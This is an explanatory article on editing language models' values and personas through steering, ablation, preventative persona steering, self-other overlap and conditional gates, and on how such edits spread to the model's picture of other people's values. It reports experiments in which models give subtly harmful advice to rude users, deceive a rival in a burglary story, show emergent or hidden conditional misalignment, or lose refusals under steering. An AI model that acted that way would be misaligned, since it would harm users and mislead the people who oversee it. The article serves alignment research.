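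*Story Imprinting* (2026) avoids this second problem by using only stories about humans. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 third-person stories in which one character helps another. In 100 of these stories, the person asking for help becomes insulting, and the helper responds with advice that sounds friendly but is subtly harmful. The researchers then tested the Assistant in ordinary conversations about other subjects. It gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user became rude, and never when the user stayed polite. After training on harmless stories alone, the rate with rude users was 0.9%.

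A second experiment comes closer to attribution, because the characters never state the preference that the model picks up. Helpers in these stories gave good advice about spreadsheets and good emotional support, and only the narrator's descriptions of their body language suggested which they enjoyed. The researchers trained Kimi-K2.6 on one version of the stories and then had the Assistant choose between tasks:

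| Stories used in training | Chose spreadsheets over emotional support | Chose puzzles over comforting books and films |
|---|---|---|
| Helpers enjoy spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| No preference implied | 43% | 36% |
| Helpers dislike spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

To learn this, the network had to infer what a character liked from details such as a pause over the keyboard. The Assistant then expressed the preference as its own, and the preference partly carried over to puzzles, which weren't in the stories. A shared topic or style can't easily explain this, since the stories contained no statements of preference to copy. But the result only concerns stated choices, and the researchers didn't check whether the Assistant worked less carefully on tasks it now disliked.

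The Assistant picks up traits more readily from some characters than from others. In another experiment, helpful characters had one odd habit, such as talking about bees when told not to do something, and dismissive characters had another, such as talking about crows. After training on both, the Assistant showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. When a system prompt made the model dismissive, the pattern reversed. The network had therefore learned both habits and linked each to a kind of character.

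Moral views transferred in a similar way. Characters in some stories argued for putting future generations first, while those in others argued for people alive today. Details such as a sweatshirt or a cup linked each character to a university. GPT-4.1 gave future-focused answers to open questions 54.8% of the time when the characters from elite universities favoured future generations, 21.1% when they favoured people alive today, and 27.5% when universities were assigned at random. A test with pairs of charities was less clear, because training on the stories with randomly assigned universities was enough to raise future-focused choices from 16.3% to 69.2%.

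In most of these experiments, the model learned to write the stories as the Assistant's reply to a user, which could have tied the characters' traits to the Assistant. The researchers also trained a base model on the stories without any chat format, and the traits still passed mainly to similar personas. But the effect was much weaker when they mixed the stories with text similar to pretraining data, so ordinary fiction may have less influence than these results suggest.

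The results fit the idea that the Assistant shares representations with human characters, but they complicate the persona selection model. Writing a story about a rude customer and a vengeful helper gives little evidence about who the Assistant is, and no familiar type of character talks about bees when told not to do something. *Story Imprinting* proposes that the network learns a link from an internal state, such as "a helpful character has just been insulted", to a behaviour. The link then applies wherever the state is similar enough, including in a chat. On this account, the Assistant can acquire a trait without the network recording that the trait belongs to the Assistant. The researchers measured behaviour, not activations, so they can't say which features make two states similar. In preliminary tests, stories about AIs had no significantly greater effect than stories about humans,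 so it seems to matter little whether the character is an AI.

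## What changes when a shared value direction is edited

OpenAI's researchers found a feature for villains in books, and the same feature also drives misconduct by the Assistant. A developer who wanted a kinder Assistant might weaken that feature, then find that the model writes unconvincing villains or misses the malice in an email that a user asks about. How much an edit to the Assistant's values also changes the model's representation of other people's values depends partly on the angle between the directions that represent them.

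### How an edit spreads from one direction to another

Let *s* be the unit vector that represents loyalty as the model's own value, and *o* the unit vector that represents it as someone else's. Their cosine is *c* = *s·o*. Suppose an activation *h* = *ko* represents only the other person's loyalty, so a probe along *o* returns *k*.

Ablating *s* gives

*h*′ = *h* − (*s·h*)*s* = *k*(*o* − *cs*)

and the reading along *o* becomes

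*o·h*′ = *k*(1 − *c*²)

A fraction 1 − *c*² of the reading remains. The cosine is squared because the overlap determines both how much of *h* lies along *s* and how much of that part the probe along *o* was picking up.

Steering by adding a multiple *a* of *s* gives

*o*·(*h* + *as*) = *k* + *ac*

so the reading shifts by *a* times *c*, whatever it was before. The cosines in this table are illustrative and don't come from any model:

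| Cosine *c* | Fraction left after ablation | Shift from steering | A reading of 10 after ablation | A reading of 10 after steering with *a* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.1*a* | 9.9 | 10.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.7*a* | 5.1 | 13.5 |
| 1 | 0 | *a* | 0 | 15 |

At a cosine of 0.1, ablation does almost no damage, but strong steering still can. Steering with *a* = 50 shifts the reading by 5, half its original value.

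A researcher who knows both directions can correct for the overlap by steering along *s* − *co* instead. This leaves the reading along *o* unchanged, because *o*·(*s* − *co*) = *c* − *c* = 0, and moves the reading along *s* by 1 − *c*² for each unit added. At a cosine of 0.7, the researcher has to add about twice as many units to change the model's own loyalty by the same amount. At a cosine of 1, this correction is impossible because *s* − *co* is zero.

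### Why a small cosine doesn't make an edit safe

This arithmetic describes readings at one layer, but behaviour depends on what later layers do with them. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, tested how well the angles between directions predict behaviour. They steered three open models along directions for around 50 behaviours, such as thoroughness, and had another model score the replies on 67 behaviours. Between a third and a half of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours they tested showed a side effect. The cosine of the angle between two directions explained at most 19% of the variation in these effects.

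One problem is that a cosine is symmetric, so according to the formula, adding *a* units of *s* shifts the reading along *o* by *ac*, and adding *a* units of *o* shifts the reading along *s* by the same amount. Yet in 18 to 26% of the pairs where each behaviour significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

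Ong and colleagues studied different behaviours rather than a single value attributed to different holders, so the cosine might predict more for loyalty. But they found that a low cosine with the refusal direction did not mean that an edit would leave refusals unchanged.

They improved their predictions by learning from ordinary, unsteered text how a change at one layer shows up four or five layers later, and then applying probes at the later layer. This gave the correct sign for 68 to 78% of the side effects it flagged as large. A researcher could use the same method to estimate whether editing the Assistant's loyalty would raise or lower the loyalty that the network attributes to a user.

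### The same edit under each arrangement

In the usual form of ablation, which *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) sets out, researchers remove a direction at every token and in every layer. The edit therefore also reaches the tokens where the user is speaking and those that describe Marta. If a researcher removes the direction that represents the Assistant's loyalty in this way, the three possible arrangements predict different changes:

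| What might change | Separate directions | Shared direction with owner marker | Speaker-relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Assistant's own choices | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Choices the model makes as Marta | No, if the network files Marta under "others" | Yes | Yes |
| Third-person descriptions of Marta | No | Yes | No, except perhaps her quoted speech |
| How the network represents the user's values | No | Yes | Only at the user's own tokens |

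If a model has separate directions for its own loyalty and other people's, a researcher who finds the right one can edit it without changing the other. A loyalty direction derived from stories about engineers like Marta would be the one for other people's loyalty. Strengthening it could make the model describe everyone as loyal without making the Assistant any more loyal.

Even then, the Assistant's advice might change for an ordinary reason. A model that represents the user's colleagues as devoted to one another may advise the user to stay with them, as a person would if told the same thing. So a change in advice after an edit to attributed values does not prove that the two kinds of value share a direction.

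If a model uses the same direction to represent its own values and those it attributes to others, an edit learned from stories would also change the Assistant's conduct, but the model may become worse at understanding people. If a developer removed cruelty from a shared direction, the model might describe a user's abusive partner as merely tactless, or fail to anticipate a hostile move by an opponent in a negotiation.

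Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, give an example of an edit that spread in this way, although it concerned minds and not values. They found a direction along which three small open models became more likely to agree that they were conscious, and steered the models along it. The models then rated how much of a mind various things have, from 0 to 10:

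| | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.17 | 7.04 |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 6.95 |
| Technological objects | 1.88 | 6.82 |
| Natural objects | 2.26 | 6.99 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 7.54 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.11 |

The researchers chose the direction because editing it changed the models' claims about themselves, but the edit also changed what the models said about animals and machines. It hardly affected their accuracy on tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs.

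The rating for humans barely moved, which could mean that the network represents human minds separately. But every other rating ended up near 7, where the human rating already was, so the steering may push all ratings towards that level. A general tendency to give higher ratings would also produce much of the pattern in this table.

In a speaker-relative arrangement, an edit aimed at the model's "self" would reach every character the model voices. This is a realistic possibility for emotions, since Sofroniew and colleagues found nearly perpendicular directions for the present speaker's emotions and the other speaker's. Such an edit could help when users ask the model to play someone without scruples, because the edited value would stay in place, but it would also make a convincing villain's monologue harder to write. If the direction only represents whatever the present character favours,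 as Gilg and colleagues' preference direction may do, strengthening it will make a cruel character crueller.

### Pointing a model's goal at its concept of human values

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed a far more ambitious edit, which would replace a system's goal altogether. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, calls it "Just Retarget the Search". It relies on two assumptions. The first is that the system has formed an internal concept of something worth aiming at, such as human values, the user's intentions or corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction). The second is that it contains a general-purpose search process, which can take any goal and look for a plan to achieve it, much as a route planner can take any destination. The developer would then:

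1. find the concept inside the system,
2. find the search process, and
3. connect the concept to the search process as its goal.

If this worked, it would solve what researchers call the inner alignment problem, which is that training may leave a system with a different goal from the one its developers intended. The developers would set the goal directly, though they would still have to choose a good one.

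A system's concept of human values attributes those values to other people. The proposal therefore needs the concept to keep track of whose values they are when it becomes a goal. Suppose a user wants to retire to a quiet village. If the developer copies that desire into the system without specifying whose it is, the system itself will want to retire to a quiet village. The intended goal is for the user to get what the user wants. A shared direction for wanting a quiet life doesn't encode who wants it, so the developer would also have to connect the owner marker. In a speaker-relative arrangement, a goal set to "the present speaker's values" would switch from the user's values to the villain's when the villain speaks.

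The proposal also requires that the search process can use the concept. If the network represents other people's values along directions separate from its own, it may use those directions only to describe and predict people, and the search process may not be able to use them as goals. Wentworth's third step would then have to connect them to the search process. If the directions are shared, that connection may already exist.

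Wentworth raises further difficulties. The target may not exist ready-made inside the system, in which case the developer would have to compose it from simpler concepts there. "User intention" is probably easier to compose than "human values". The developer would probably also have to repeat the edit during training, so that the system never becomes capable while pursuing the wrong goal. Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

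In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, critics mostly dispute the second assumption. One gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with specialized rules for judging who is winning. If you told it to collect as many pawns as possible instead of winning, most of those rules and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. An AI system might likewise consist largely of shortcuts suited to its original goal.

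Wentworth replies that many shortcuts depend more on the environment than on the goal. In a maze, the straight-line distance to a point is a helpful guide whichever point you are trying to reach. He also argues that people's minds must contain some kind of retargetable search, because people take on new tasks at work all the time. A search may generate many smaller goals along the way, but the developer would only need to change the "outermost" goal. His critic accepted that a system could be built like that, but still expected real ones to be more specialized.

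Gilg and colleagues' preference direction is perhaps the closest known thing to a goal input in chat models, since adding it to a task's tokens controls which task Gemma picks. But removing it changed almost none of Gemma's choices, so a developer who edited only that direction would leave most of the old goal in place.

At the end of 2025, *The Plan − 2025 Update* still described retargeting as the last step of Wentworth's research programme. Most of that programme concerns the first assumption, particularly which concepts very different minds would all form. A commenter objects that love and humour may be natural concepts only for minds built like ours, and that how people extend their values to new situations also depends on how human minds work.

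The objection seems weaker for language models, which learn from human writing. Han and colleagues' value vectors roughly reproduced the circle that psychologists found in people, so those models have learned which human values go together. But the circle doesn't show whether models can do the harder task of extending values to situations nobody has written about.

### Merging self and other on purpose

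Sharing could be the reason an edit works at all, although so far it has mostly looked like a nuisance. A model has already learned a great deal about kindness from text about kind people. If its own conduct depends on the representations it learned from that text, developers can use them instead of building kindness from scratch.

Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, tried to increase the sharing. They gave each of three models a story in which it is in a house with a burglar called Bob. One room contains an expensive object and another contains a cheap one. Both the model and Bob want to steal the expensive object, but only the model knows which room it is in. If Bob asks which room to try and the model sends him to the one with the cheap object, that counts as deception.

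The researchers then fine-tuned the models on pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they were about "you" or Bob, such as which room you would suggest to yourself and which you would suggest to Bob. They penalized the squared difference between the two activations at one layer:

loss = mean of (*A*_self − *A*_other)²

| Model | Deceptive answers before | Deceptive answers after | Correct about where Bob thinks an object is, after |
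|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 17.3% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 9.4% | 100% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 2.7% | 95.2% |

Asking the models to be honest had almost no effect. The last column gives scores on a separate story in which Bob and the model have seen the same object in different places. All three models scored 100% on this story before training, so the scores in the column show that merging the representations did little harm to their ability to distinguish Bob's belief from their own.

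This gives some support to the view that sharing can make an edit effective, but a simpler explanation is that the fine-tuning just taught the models to give Bob whatever answer they would give themselves, at least in stories like this one. That answer would be honest, since nobody has a reason to deceive themselves about where the loot is. In a story about a treasure hunt, the fine-tuning reduced Mistral's deceptive answers only from 100% to 99.7%, but the two larger models stopped deceiving completely.

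The check on Bob's beliefs also doesn't test whether the model represents his desires. After training, a model could still represent where Bob thinks the object is but no longer represent him as a rival who wants to steal it. The trained models give a burglar the location of the valuables. This is more honest, but we would also expect it if training had made the models worse at recognising opponents.

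### Edits that apply to only one owner

A developer could try to keep the force of a shared direction and avoid the damage by switching the edit on only when the activation carries a marker of the right owner. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, developed the general technique for refusals. In its basic form,

*h*′ = *h* + *f*(sim(*h*, proj_*m* *h*)) · *αv*

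Here *v* is the direction that changes the behaviour and *m* is a direction for the condition. The projection proj_*m* *h* is the part of *h* that lies along *m*, and "sim" is the cosine similarity between that part and *h*. The function *f* is a gate that equals 1 if the similarity is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. When *m* represented harmful requests and *v* represented refusal, a small Qwen model refused to write a story glorifying suicide but still answered a question about countries that use the euro.

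For an edit to the Assistant's loyalty, *v* would be the loyalty direction and *m* a marker that the loyalty belongs to the Assistant. To gate by owner, the formula would need one change, which is to use the signed value *m·h*. The current similarity is |*m·h*| divided by the lengths of *m* and *h*, so it is never negative. On an axis with the Assistant at one end and a demon at the other, a strongly demonic token would therefore open the gate too.

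Even a corrected gate will sometimes misread the marker. In Lee and colleagues' method, once the condition is met, the edit stays on for all the text that follows. As an invented example, suppose the gate wrongly opens on 5% of tokens where Marta's disloyal brother is speaking, and that these errors are independent. After 20 such tokens, the chance that it has opened at least once is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Once it opens, the brother's loyalty is edited as well. A gate that is recalculated at each token can close again after an error. *GAPS* (2026) describes newer gates of this kind, including one that adjusts a single entry of the activation only while that entry looks more typical of the unwanted behaviour.

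A marker can also correctly identify who is speaking without identifying whose value is being described. When the Assistant says "You obviously care about your colleagues", the value belongs to the user. A gate that detects when the Assistant is speaking would still edit the model's representation of the user's loyalty.

A different failure occurs when a user persuades the model to play someone else. A gate that opens only for the Assistant will close, and the new character's values will then depend on the prompt. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) found that prompts strongly influence values. It gave models the perspective of someone with a stake in a conflict, and in 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, a perspective that favoured the value strengthened its expression and an opposing one weakened it. The developer probably wants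 the gate to close for a villain in a novel, but wants it to stay open for a character giving a real user advice about explosives, and the marker may look the same in both cases.

A gate may also miss information that attention retrieves from earlier tokens, because the gate changes the activation only at the token where it is applied. Prakash and colleagues showed that a model answers a question about Carla's cup by attending back to the word "coffee" in the story. If the Assistant's reply retrieves a value stored during an earlier turn in the same way, an edit that starts with the reply will not change the stored copy.

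Berg and Kaiser's experiments with steered zones show that what a network stores can drive a later choice when no steering is active. In every model they considered, the effect needed only the zone's label followed by an empty reply, not a written description of the zone. They found no consistent pattern in whether the effect came from the stored keys or the stored values, so a developer can't rely on fixing just one.

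Information can also leak the other way. If the gate correctly edits the Assistant's loyalty in one turn, the network will store the edited activation and may retrieve it when describing Marta in the next turn, even though the gate is then closed.

### A test for any edit

Since neither the cosine nor the gate can guarantee where an edit will take effect, the developer has to measure it. For loyalty, that means comparing four things before and after the edit:

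1. The Assistant's own choices. Give it dilemmas in which loyalty is at stake but nobody mentions it, and record what it does as well as what it says. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) did this for altruism by having models divide up to $100 with another player. Steering towards altruism made the models give away more money, and also made them sound kinder.
2. Its role play. Have the model speak as loyal Marta and then as her disloyal brother, and check that each still chooses in character.
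3. Its third-person descriptions. Give it stories about the same two people, told by a narrator, and ask what each of them cares about and would do next.
4. Its reading of the user. Write messages from users who care a lot about loyalty and from others who don't, and check whether the model can still tell them apart and plan accordingly.

Testing both Marta and her brother is important because steering and ablation cause different kinds of damage. Suppose the network's readings for the two are +10 and −10, and the cosine is 0.7. Steering with *a* = 5 changes them to 13.5 and −6.5. The gap is still 20, so the model can still distinguish the siblings, but both readings have shifted toward loyalty. Ablation changes the readings to 5.1 and −5.1, which roughly halves the gap and makes the siblings harder to distinguish. Testing only Marta would show her loyalty reading rise under steering and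 fall under ablation, but not whether the model could still distinguish her from her brother.

The developer should repeat the four measurements with random directions of the same size, to rule out the effects of disturbing the network in general. They should also measure a few behaviours unrelated to loyalty. *SteeringSafety* (2025) reports 990 measurements of side effects on safety-related behaviour, of which 515 were harmful and 343 beneficial. When the researchers squared each change, harmful changes made up 84.3% of the total, so the large side effects were mostly harmful. Steering along Gilg and colleagues' preference direction could also override refusals and make the model less likely to point out ethical problems in long prompts.

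The developer should also repeat all four measurements after a long conversation, including one in which the model has played somebody else and then returned to being the Assistant. One reply per prompt can't show whether an edit's effects last. *Model vs. User* (2026) found that the effects of steering a model's values often fade or reverse over a conversation, though some methods kept their effect while a simulated user pushed the other way. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction whose effect on Gemma's answers reversed after a conversation about chakras.

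## What value and persona edits have done in experiments

Researchers who edit a model's values nearly always check how the Assistant behaves afterwards, and often whether it can still pass exams or do maths. They seldom check whether the edited model still understands what someone else, such as the user or an opponent, cares about. Among the best-known edits, only self-other overlap training came with a similar check, which tested the model's understanding of another person's beliefs rather than their values.

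### Persona vectors

In 2025 Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions for character traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination (stating invented things as fact). To find the vector for evil, researchers give a model the same questions under two kinds of system prompt. *Steering at the Source* (2026) lists one pair in which the first prompt tells the model to prioritize cruelty and the second, kindness. The researchers keep the replies that followed the prompt, and the difference in means between the evil replies and the helpful ones gives the vector *e*.

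The model speaks as the evil assistant in these replies, so the vector comes from the model acting out the role. It probably captures less of a general tendency to obey instructions than Han and colleagues' prompted vectors do, because the model follows its instructions on both sides of the subtraction.

Inference-time steering subtracts the vector while the finished model is writing. Preventative steering adds it during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. A simplified example shows why this can work. Suppose the training data calls for a reading of *t* along *e*, the network's weights supply *s*, and the researchers add *α*. If training minimizes (*s* + *α* − *t*)², the weights end up supplying *s* = *t* − *α*. If bad medical advice calls for a reading of 5, then without steering the weights learn to supply all 5, and the model stays evil. If the researchers supply the 5 during fine-tuning,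 the weights don't learn to supply any of it, so the model isn't evil once the vector is removed.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with four datasets that cause emergent misalignment. Each arrow in the table runs from ordinary fine-tuning to fine-tuning with preventative steering along the evil vector:

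| Training data | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the trained field |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% → 0.1% | 51.6% → 51.3% |
| Bad legal advice | 25.3% → 1.0% | 22.7% → 3.9% |
| Bad medical advice | 19.8% → 0.2% | 51.7% → 29.7% |
| Bad security advice | 26.3% → 1.8% | 16.8% → 6.2% |

Steering removed about 97% of the broad misalignment on average. The model still fully learned to write insecure code, but it mostly failed to learn to give bad legal advice, perhaps because bad legal advice depends more on ill will towards the user than insecure code does. Each figure comes from a single run.

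The evil vector's effect on other abilities depended on the kind of training. A model fine-tuned to answer questions in Faroese did better with the vector than without it (48.8% against 41.6%). But the vector hurt maths performance in a small experiment with reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own answers. Ordinary training raised a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on maths problems from 66% to 91%. With weak steering the score stayed at 66%, and with strong steering it fell to 38%, possibly because a steered model writes worse answers and learns only from those. Telling the model in its system prompt that it was evil did not cause this harm.

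The toy version also predicts that preventative steering on harmless data will push the trait below its starting level, because when *t* is 0 the weights learn to supply −*α*. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, found something like this when they trained Qwen on sound medical answers. Sycophancy and hallucination fell from their usual levels to about zero, with almost no loss on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge.

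Researchers also taught the model 1,000 facts about events after its original training data ended, which made it hallucinate more. Steering the finished model until hallucination returned to normal cut its accuracy on the new facts from 93% to 37%. Preventative steering also returned hallucination to normal, but accuracy fell only to 79%.

However, a model's other behavior can change even when its exam score stays steady. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data that teaches hallucination, with increasing amounts of preventative steering, and measured how often the models carried out harmful requests. On one benchmark the rate fell from 61% to 22% in Llama 3.1 8B, from 72% to 4% in Qwen2.5 7B and from 91% to 6% in Qwen2.5 14B. Hallucination, the steering vector's intended target, fell much less, and no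 model's score for it went below 70%. MMLU scores moved by at most 2.1 percentage points in any series of runs.

Training on the hallucination data had made the models refuse less often, so the steering may mainly have restored those refusals. Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects, improving results on some safety benchmarks and worsening them on others.

None of these three studies reports whether a model steered away from evil still understands evil people. Inference-time steering changes activations while the model is running, so it could directly disturb how the model represents the author of a threatening letter. Preventative steering is applied only during training, so any loss would have to come through changes to the weights. An easy first test would be to give both edited models the same letter and ask what its author wants.

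Restoring one value also doesn't restore the others. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a Llama 3.3 70B model that gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. Steering it along an honesty vector from the original model raised its honesty score from 46% to 79%, above the original model's 56%. The steered model still gave misaligned answers 24% of the time, or 21% with a second steering method.

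### Removing unwanted directions during training

In 2025, Helena Casademunt and colleagues used concept ablation fine-tuning, which ablates directions for unwanted concepts throughout fine-tuning so that the network can't rely on those directions to fit the data. They found the directions with either a sparse autoencoder or principal component analysis, which picks out the directions along which activations vary most.

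Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, compare this method with their own, called GRASP, on a 32-billion-parameter coding model trained to write insecure code:

| Method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Insecure code when asked for code |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| Concept ablation, principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
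| Concept ablation, sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP | 0.0% | 92.3% |

A high number in the last column counts as success because it means the model learned what the training data taught. The model wrote insecure code 39.9% of the time before fine-tuning, so ordinary training added 54 percentage points. With concept ablation, the increase was 9 points smaller using principal components and about 7 points smaller using the autoencoder.

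Gilligan-Lee and colleagues blame this loss on the ablation itself. A direction for malice may also help with legitimate work, and ablation removes it for every purpose. They want to remove only the new link that fine-tuning forms between malice and the task. GRASP therefore runs the fine-tuning once, finds the dominant pattern in how each weight matrix changed, and starts again from the original model. That pattern consists of an output direction *u* and an input direction *v*. On the second run, GRASP removes the same pattern from each gradient *g*, the matrix of changes that training is about to make:

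*g* ← *g* − (*u*ᵀ*gv*) *uv*ᵀ

Suppose *u* and *v* both point along the first axis, and *g* has rows (3, 1) and (2, 4). Then *u*ᵀ*gv* is 3, and removing it from the first entry leaves rows (0, 1) and (2, 4). Training can't change the corresponding weight, but that weight keeps the value it had before fine-tuning.

This is close to what a developer would want when it matters whose values they are. A model that helps a security team has to imagine what an attacker wants, and GRASP is meant to preserve that knowledge while keeping malice out of the Assistant's own conduct. But the researchers' evidence for preserved knowledge is the score on the trained task, and they never asked the model about anyone else's aims. They also fine-tuned a small model on mostly right-leaning posts about personal finance. Its chance of giving a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics rose from 34% to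 47%, while with GRASP it rose only to 40%. They could easily have asked the same models how a conservative or a progressive voter would answer.

In an experiment with bad medical advice, ablating in the finished model at inference time cut misaligned answers from 2.7% to 0.3%, but the model also refused 65 of 800 harmless questions. Its score for following the style it had learned fell from 2.28 to 1.18 out of 5 on medical questions. GRASP cut misaligned answers to 0.5% and left the style score unchanged.

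These results rest mainly on general questions, which can miss misalignment that depends on context. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes versions of GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations. They looked well behaved under standard questions but gave misaligned answers when a system prompt mentioned coding, and did so more often as the share of insecure code rose. This concern may also apply to the defence that Kaczér and colleagues recommend over persona vectors, because it too mixes safe examples, though carefully chosen ones, into the training data.

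### Training a model to represent self and other alike

Most edits to the Assistant's values would be safest if the network kept those values separate from everyone else's. Carauleanu and colleagues instead tried to reduce the separation between self and other. They fine-tuned three models with a penalty on the difference between activations for "you" and for a burglar named Bob, which sharply reduced deception.

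The argument for self-other overlap training starts from neuroscience. People who perform extreme acts of altruism show more overlap than others between their brain responses to their own distress and to someone else's. People with psychopathic traits show less overlap for pain, and deceive more. A deceiver also has to keep what it knows separate from what it wants the victim to think, so blurring the two should make deception harder. The method requires little knowledge of a model's internals, because pairs of prompts represent "self" and "other". *Self-Other Overlap*, an online introduction, adds the condition that training should preserve performance.

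Performance mostly held up. Scores on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, stayed level for Mistral and fell by 0.4 to 0.5 points for the two larger models.

The evidence that overlap caused the honesty is less clear. The average squared distance between self and other activations fell by 27% in Mistral and by 47% in CalmeRys. In Gemma it didn't change in the layers the researchers had used for the other two models, although Gemma's deception had almost vanished. They then measured Gemma's attention layers and found a fall of 30%, but this was to be expected because the training directly penalized the output of an attention layer. CalmeRys, which had the largest fall, was also the only model that ever got Bob's belief wrong after training. Three models are too few to establish a trend, though one would expect this result if more overlap makes it harder for a model to tell people apart.

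A second experiment used two simulated agents, blue and red, in a space with a goal and a decoy. Only blue could tell the goal from the decoy, and red tended to follow blue. The researchers first rewarded blue for luring red to the decoy. They then trained blue to have similar activations whether or not red was in view, with an extra loss term to keep its movements close to the old ones. Afterward, blue behaved much like an agent that had never had a reason to deceive.

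Carauleanu and colleagues count this as further support. A more mundane explanation is that the "self" case is just the case where red is out of view. Training blue to respond the same way whether or not red is in view teaches it to act as if red weren't there, and an agent that ignores red can't lure it. The experiment didn't test whether blue could still predict red's movements, a test that would help decide between the two explanations.

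*Artificial Empathy* (2026), which proposes a rival method, calls self-other overlap mainly intuition-driven and says that it depends on correctly identifying the representations of self and other. The second criticism is fair for the prompt pairs, because "You" and "Bob" differ in grammar and familiarity as well as in whom they refer to, and the penalty applies to all of these differences.

Critics also argue that overlap won't last. If a system treats Marta's bonus as its own, it will predict a reward it doesn't receive, and further training will correct the mistake. Defenders answer that people never fully unlearn their overlap, so other pressures must sustain it, but nobody knows whether those pressures exist for a language model. Overlap might not lead to kindness either, because a system that suffers whenever people suffer could end its own suffering by getting rid of the people.

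The researchers accept that many tasks require a clear distinction between self and other, and they expect larger experiments on language models to include a term that protects performance. They also suggest a future version that would bring together a model's representations of its own preferences and the user's. That would be much closer to editing values than the burglar story is. The first test of that version should be whether the model can still recognize when a user wants something the Assistant would rather avoid.

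### Separating one kind of good from another

Edits can also spread between different kinds of value. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) studied moral, grammatical and economic good in *Value Entanglement*. Their experiment doesn't vary whose values are involved, but it is a good example of how to measure unintended spread.

The first set had 17 sentences about actions, from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer medicine, each in four versions with increasingly many grammatical errors. In the second set, the grammar stayed correct and the price of an irrelevant object varied, such as a nurse's watch costing $25 or $7,500. Morality therefore varied independently of grammar and of price. People easily separated morality from grammar, and their ratings of the two had a correlation of only 0.05.

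Qwen2.5-7B's grammar ratings correlated with the morality of the sentences at 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, it gave −3.77 for grammar to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop. The correlation was still 0.40 among sentences that were equally predictable to the model, so it wasn't just because immoral and ungrammatical sentences are both unusual. The model's price ratings also correlated more closely with the morality of the story (0.73) than with the real price (0.30), but its moral ratings weren't affected by grammar or price. Many open models had the same problem, though the largest closed ones didn't.

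Cho and colleagues then edited the moral direction, which they had found with a difference in means. Ordinary ablation gave unreliable results, so they doubled it:

*h*′ = *h* − 2(*v·h*)*v*

The edit flips the sign of a reading, so 3 becomes −3. Applying it to Qwen's middle layers, one layer at a time, made the model's moral ratings worse, as intended, and their correlation with human ratings fell from 0.92 to 0.68. Its grammar ratings improved, and the correlation between its price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. Ratings of unrelated things, such as the size of animals, showed no consistent change.

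Cho and colleagues conclude that moral information had been interfering with the other judgements. That is probably right, but doubled ablation reverses the moral reading instead of removing it, and simple arithmetic says that a reversal shouldn't help. Suppose a grammar rating is *g* + *cm*, where *g* is how grammatical the sentence is, *m* is how moral it is, and the two are uncorrelated and vary equally. The correlation between the rating and *g* is then

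1 / √(1 + *c*²)

Reversing the moral part changes *c* to −*c* but doesn't change the correlation. If *c* is 0.7, the correlation is 0.82 before and after the reversal.

The rating improves if only part of the moral influence passes through the edited layer. If half of the 0.7 passes through that layer and half takes another route, the reversed half cancels the other and *c* falls to zero. The repair may therefore depend on editing a layer that happens to carry half the influence, which would fit the researchers' remark that the effect varied across layers. Copying the edit into another model could make the ratings worse.

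Researchers could apply the same design to a value's owners by varying the Assistant's loyalty and Marta's independently. Cho and colleagues also found the overlap in base models, so it doesn't come from the training that produces the Assistant. They suggest that it may help explain emergent misalignment, because the effects of fine-tuning on one kind of badness could spread to other kinds whose directions were already close.

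### Why a model might play villains badly

If the Assistant's misconduct and a villain's misconduct share a feature, as they seem to in GPT-4o, training an Assistant to behave well could make it worse at playing villains. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had 18 chat models play 800 fictional characters, from Jean Valjean to Joffrey Baratheon. Each prompt gave the character's traits and the scene, and told the model it was an expert actor. A language model then graded the performances, deducting points for anything out of character.

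Average scores for playing characters fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The largest drop came between flawed but good characters and egoists, who are selfish but not malicious. In one scene, a scheming fairy queen tries to talk her way into a rival king's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with insults and shoving, while GLM-4.6, the best of the models at playing villains, wrote a tense battle of wits.

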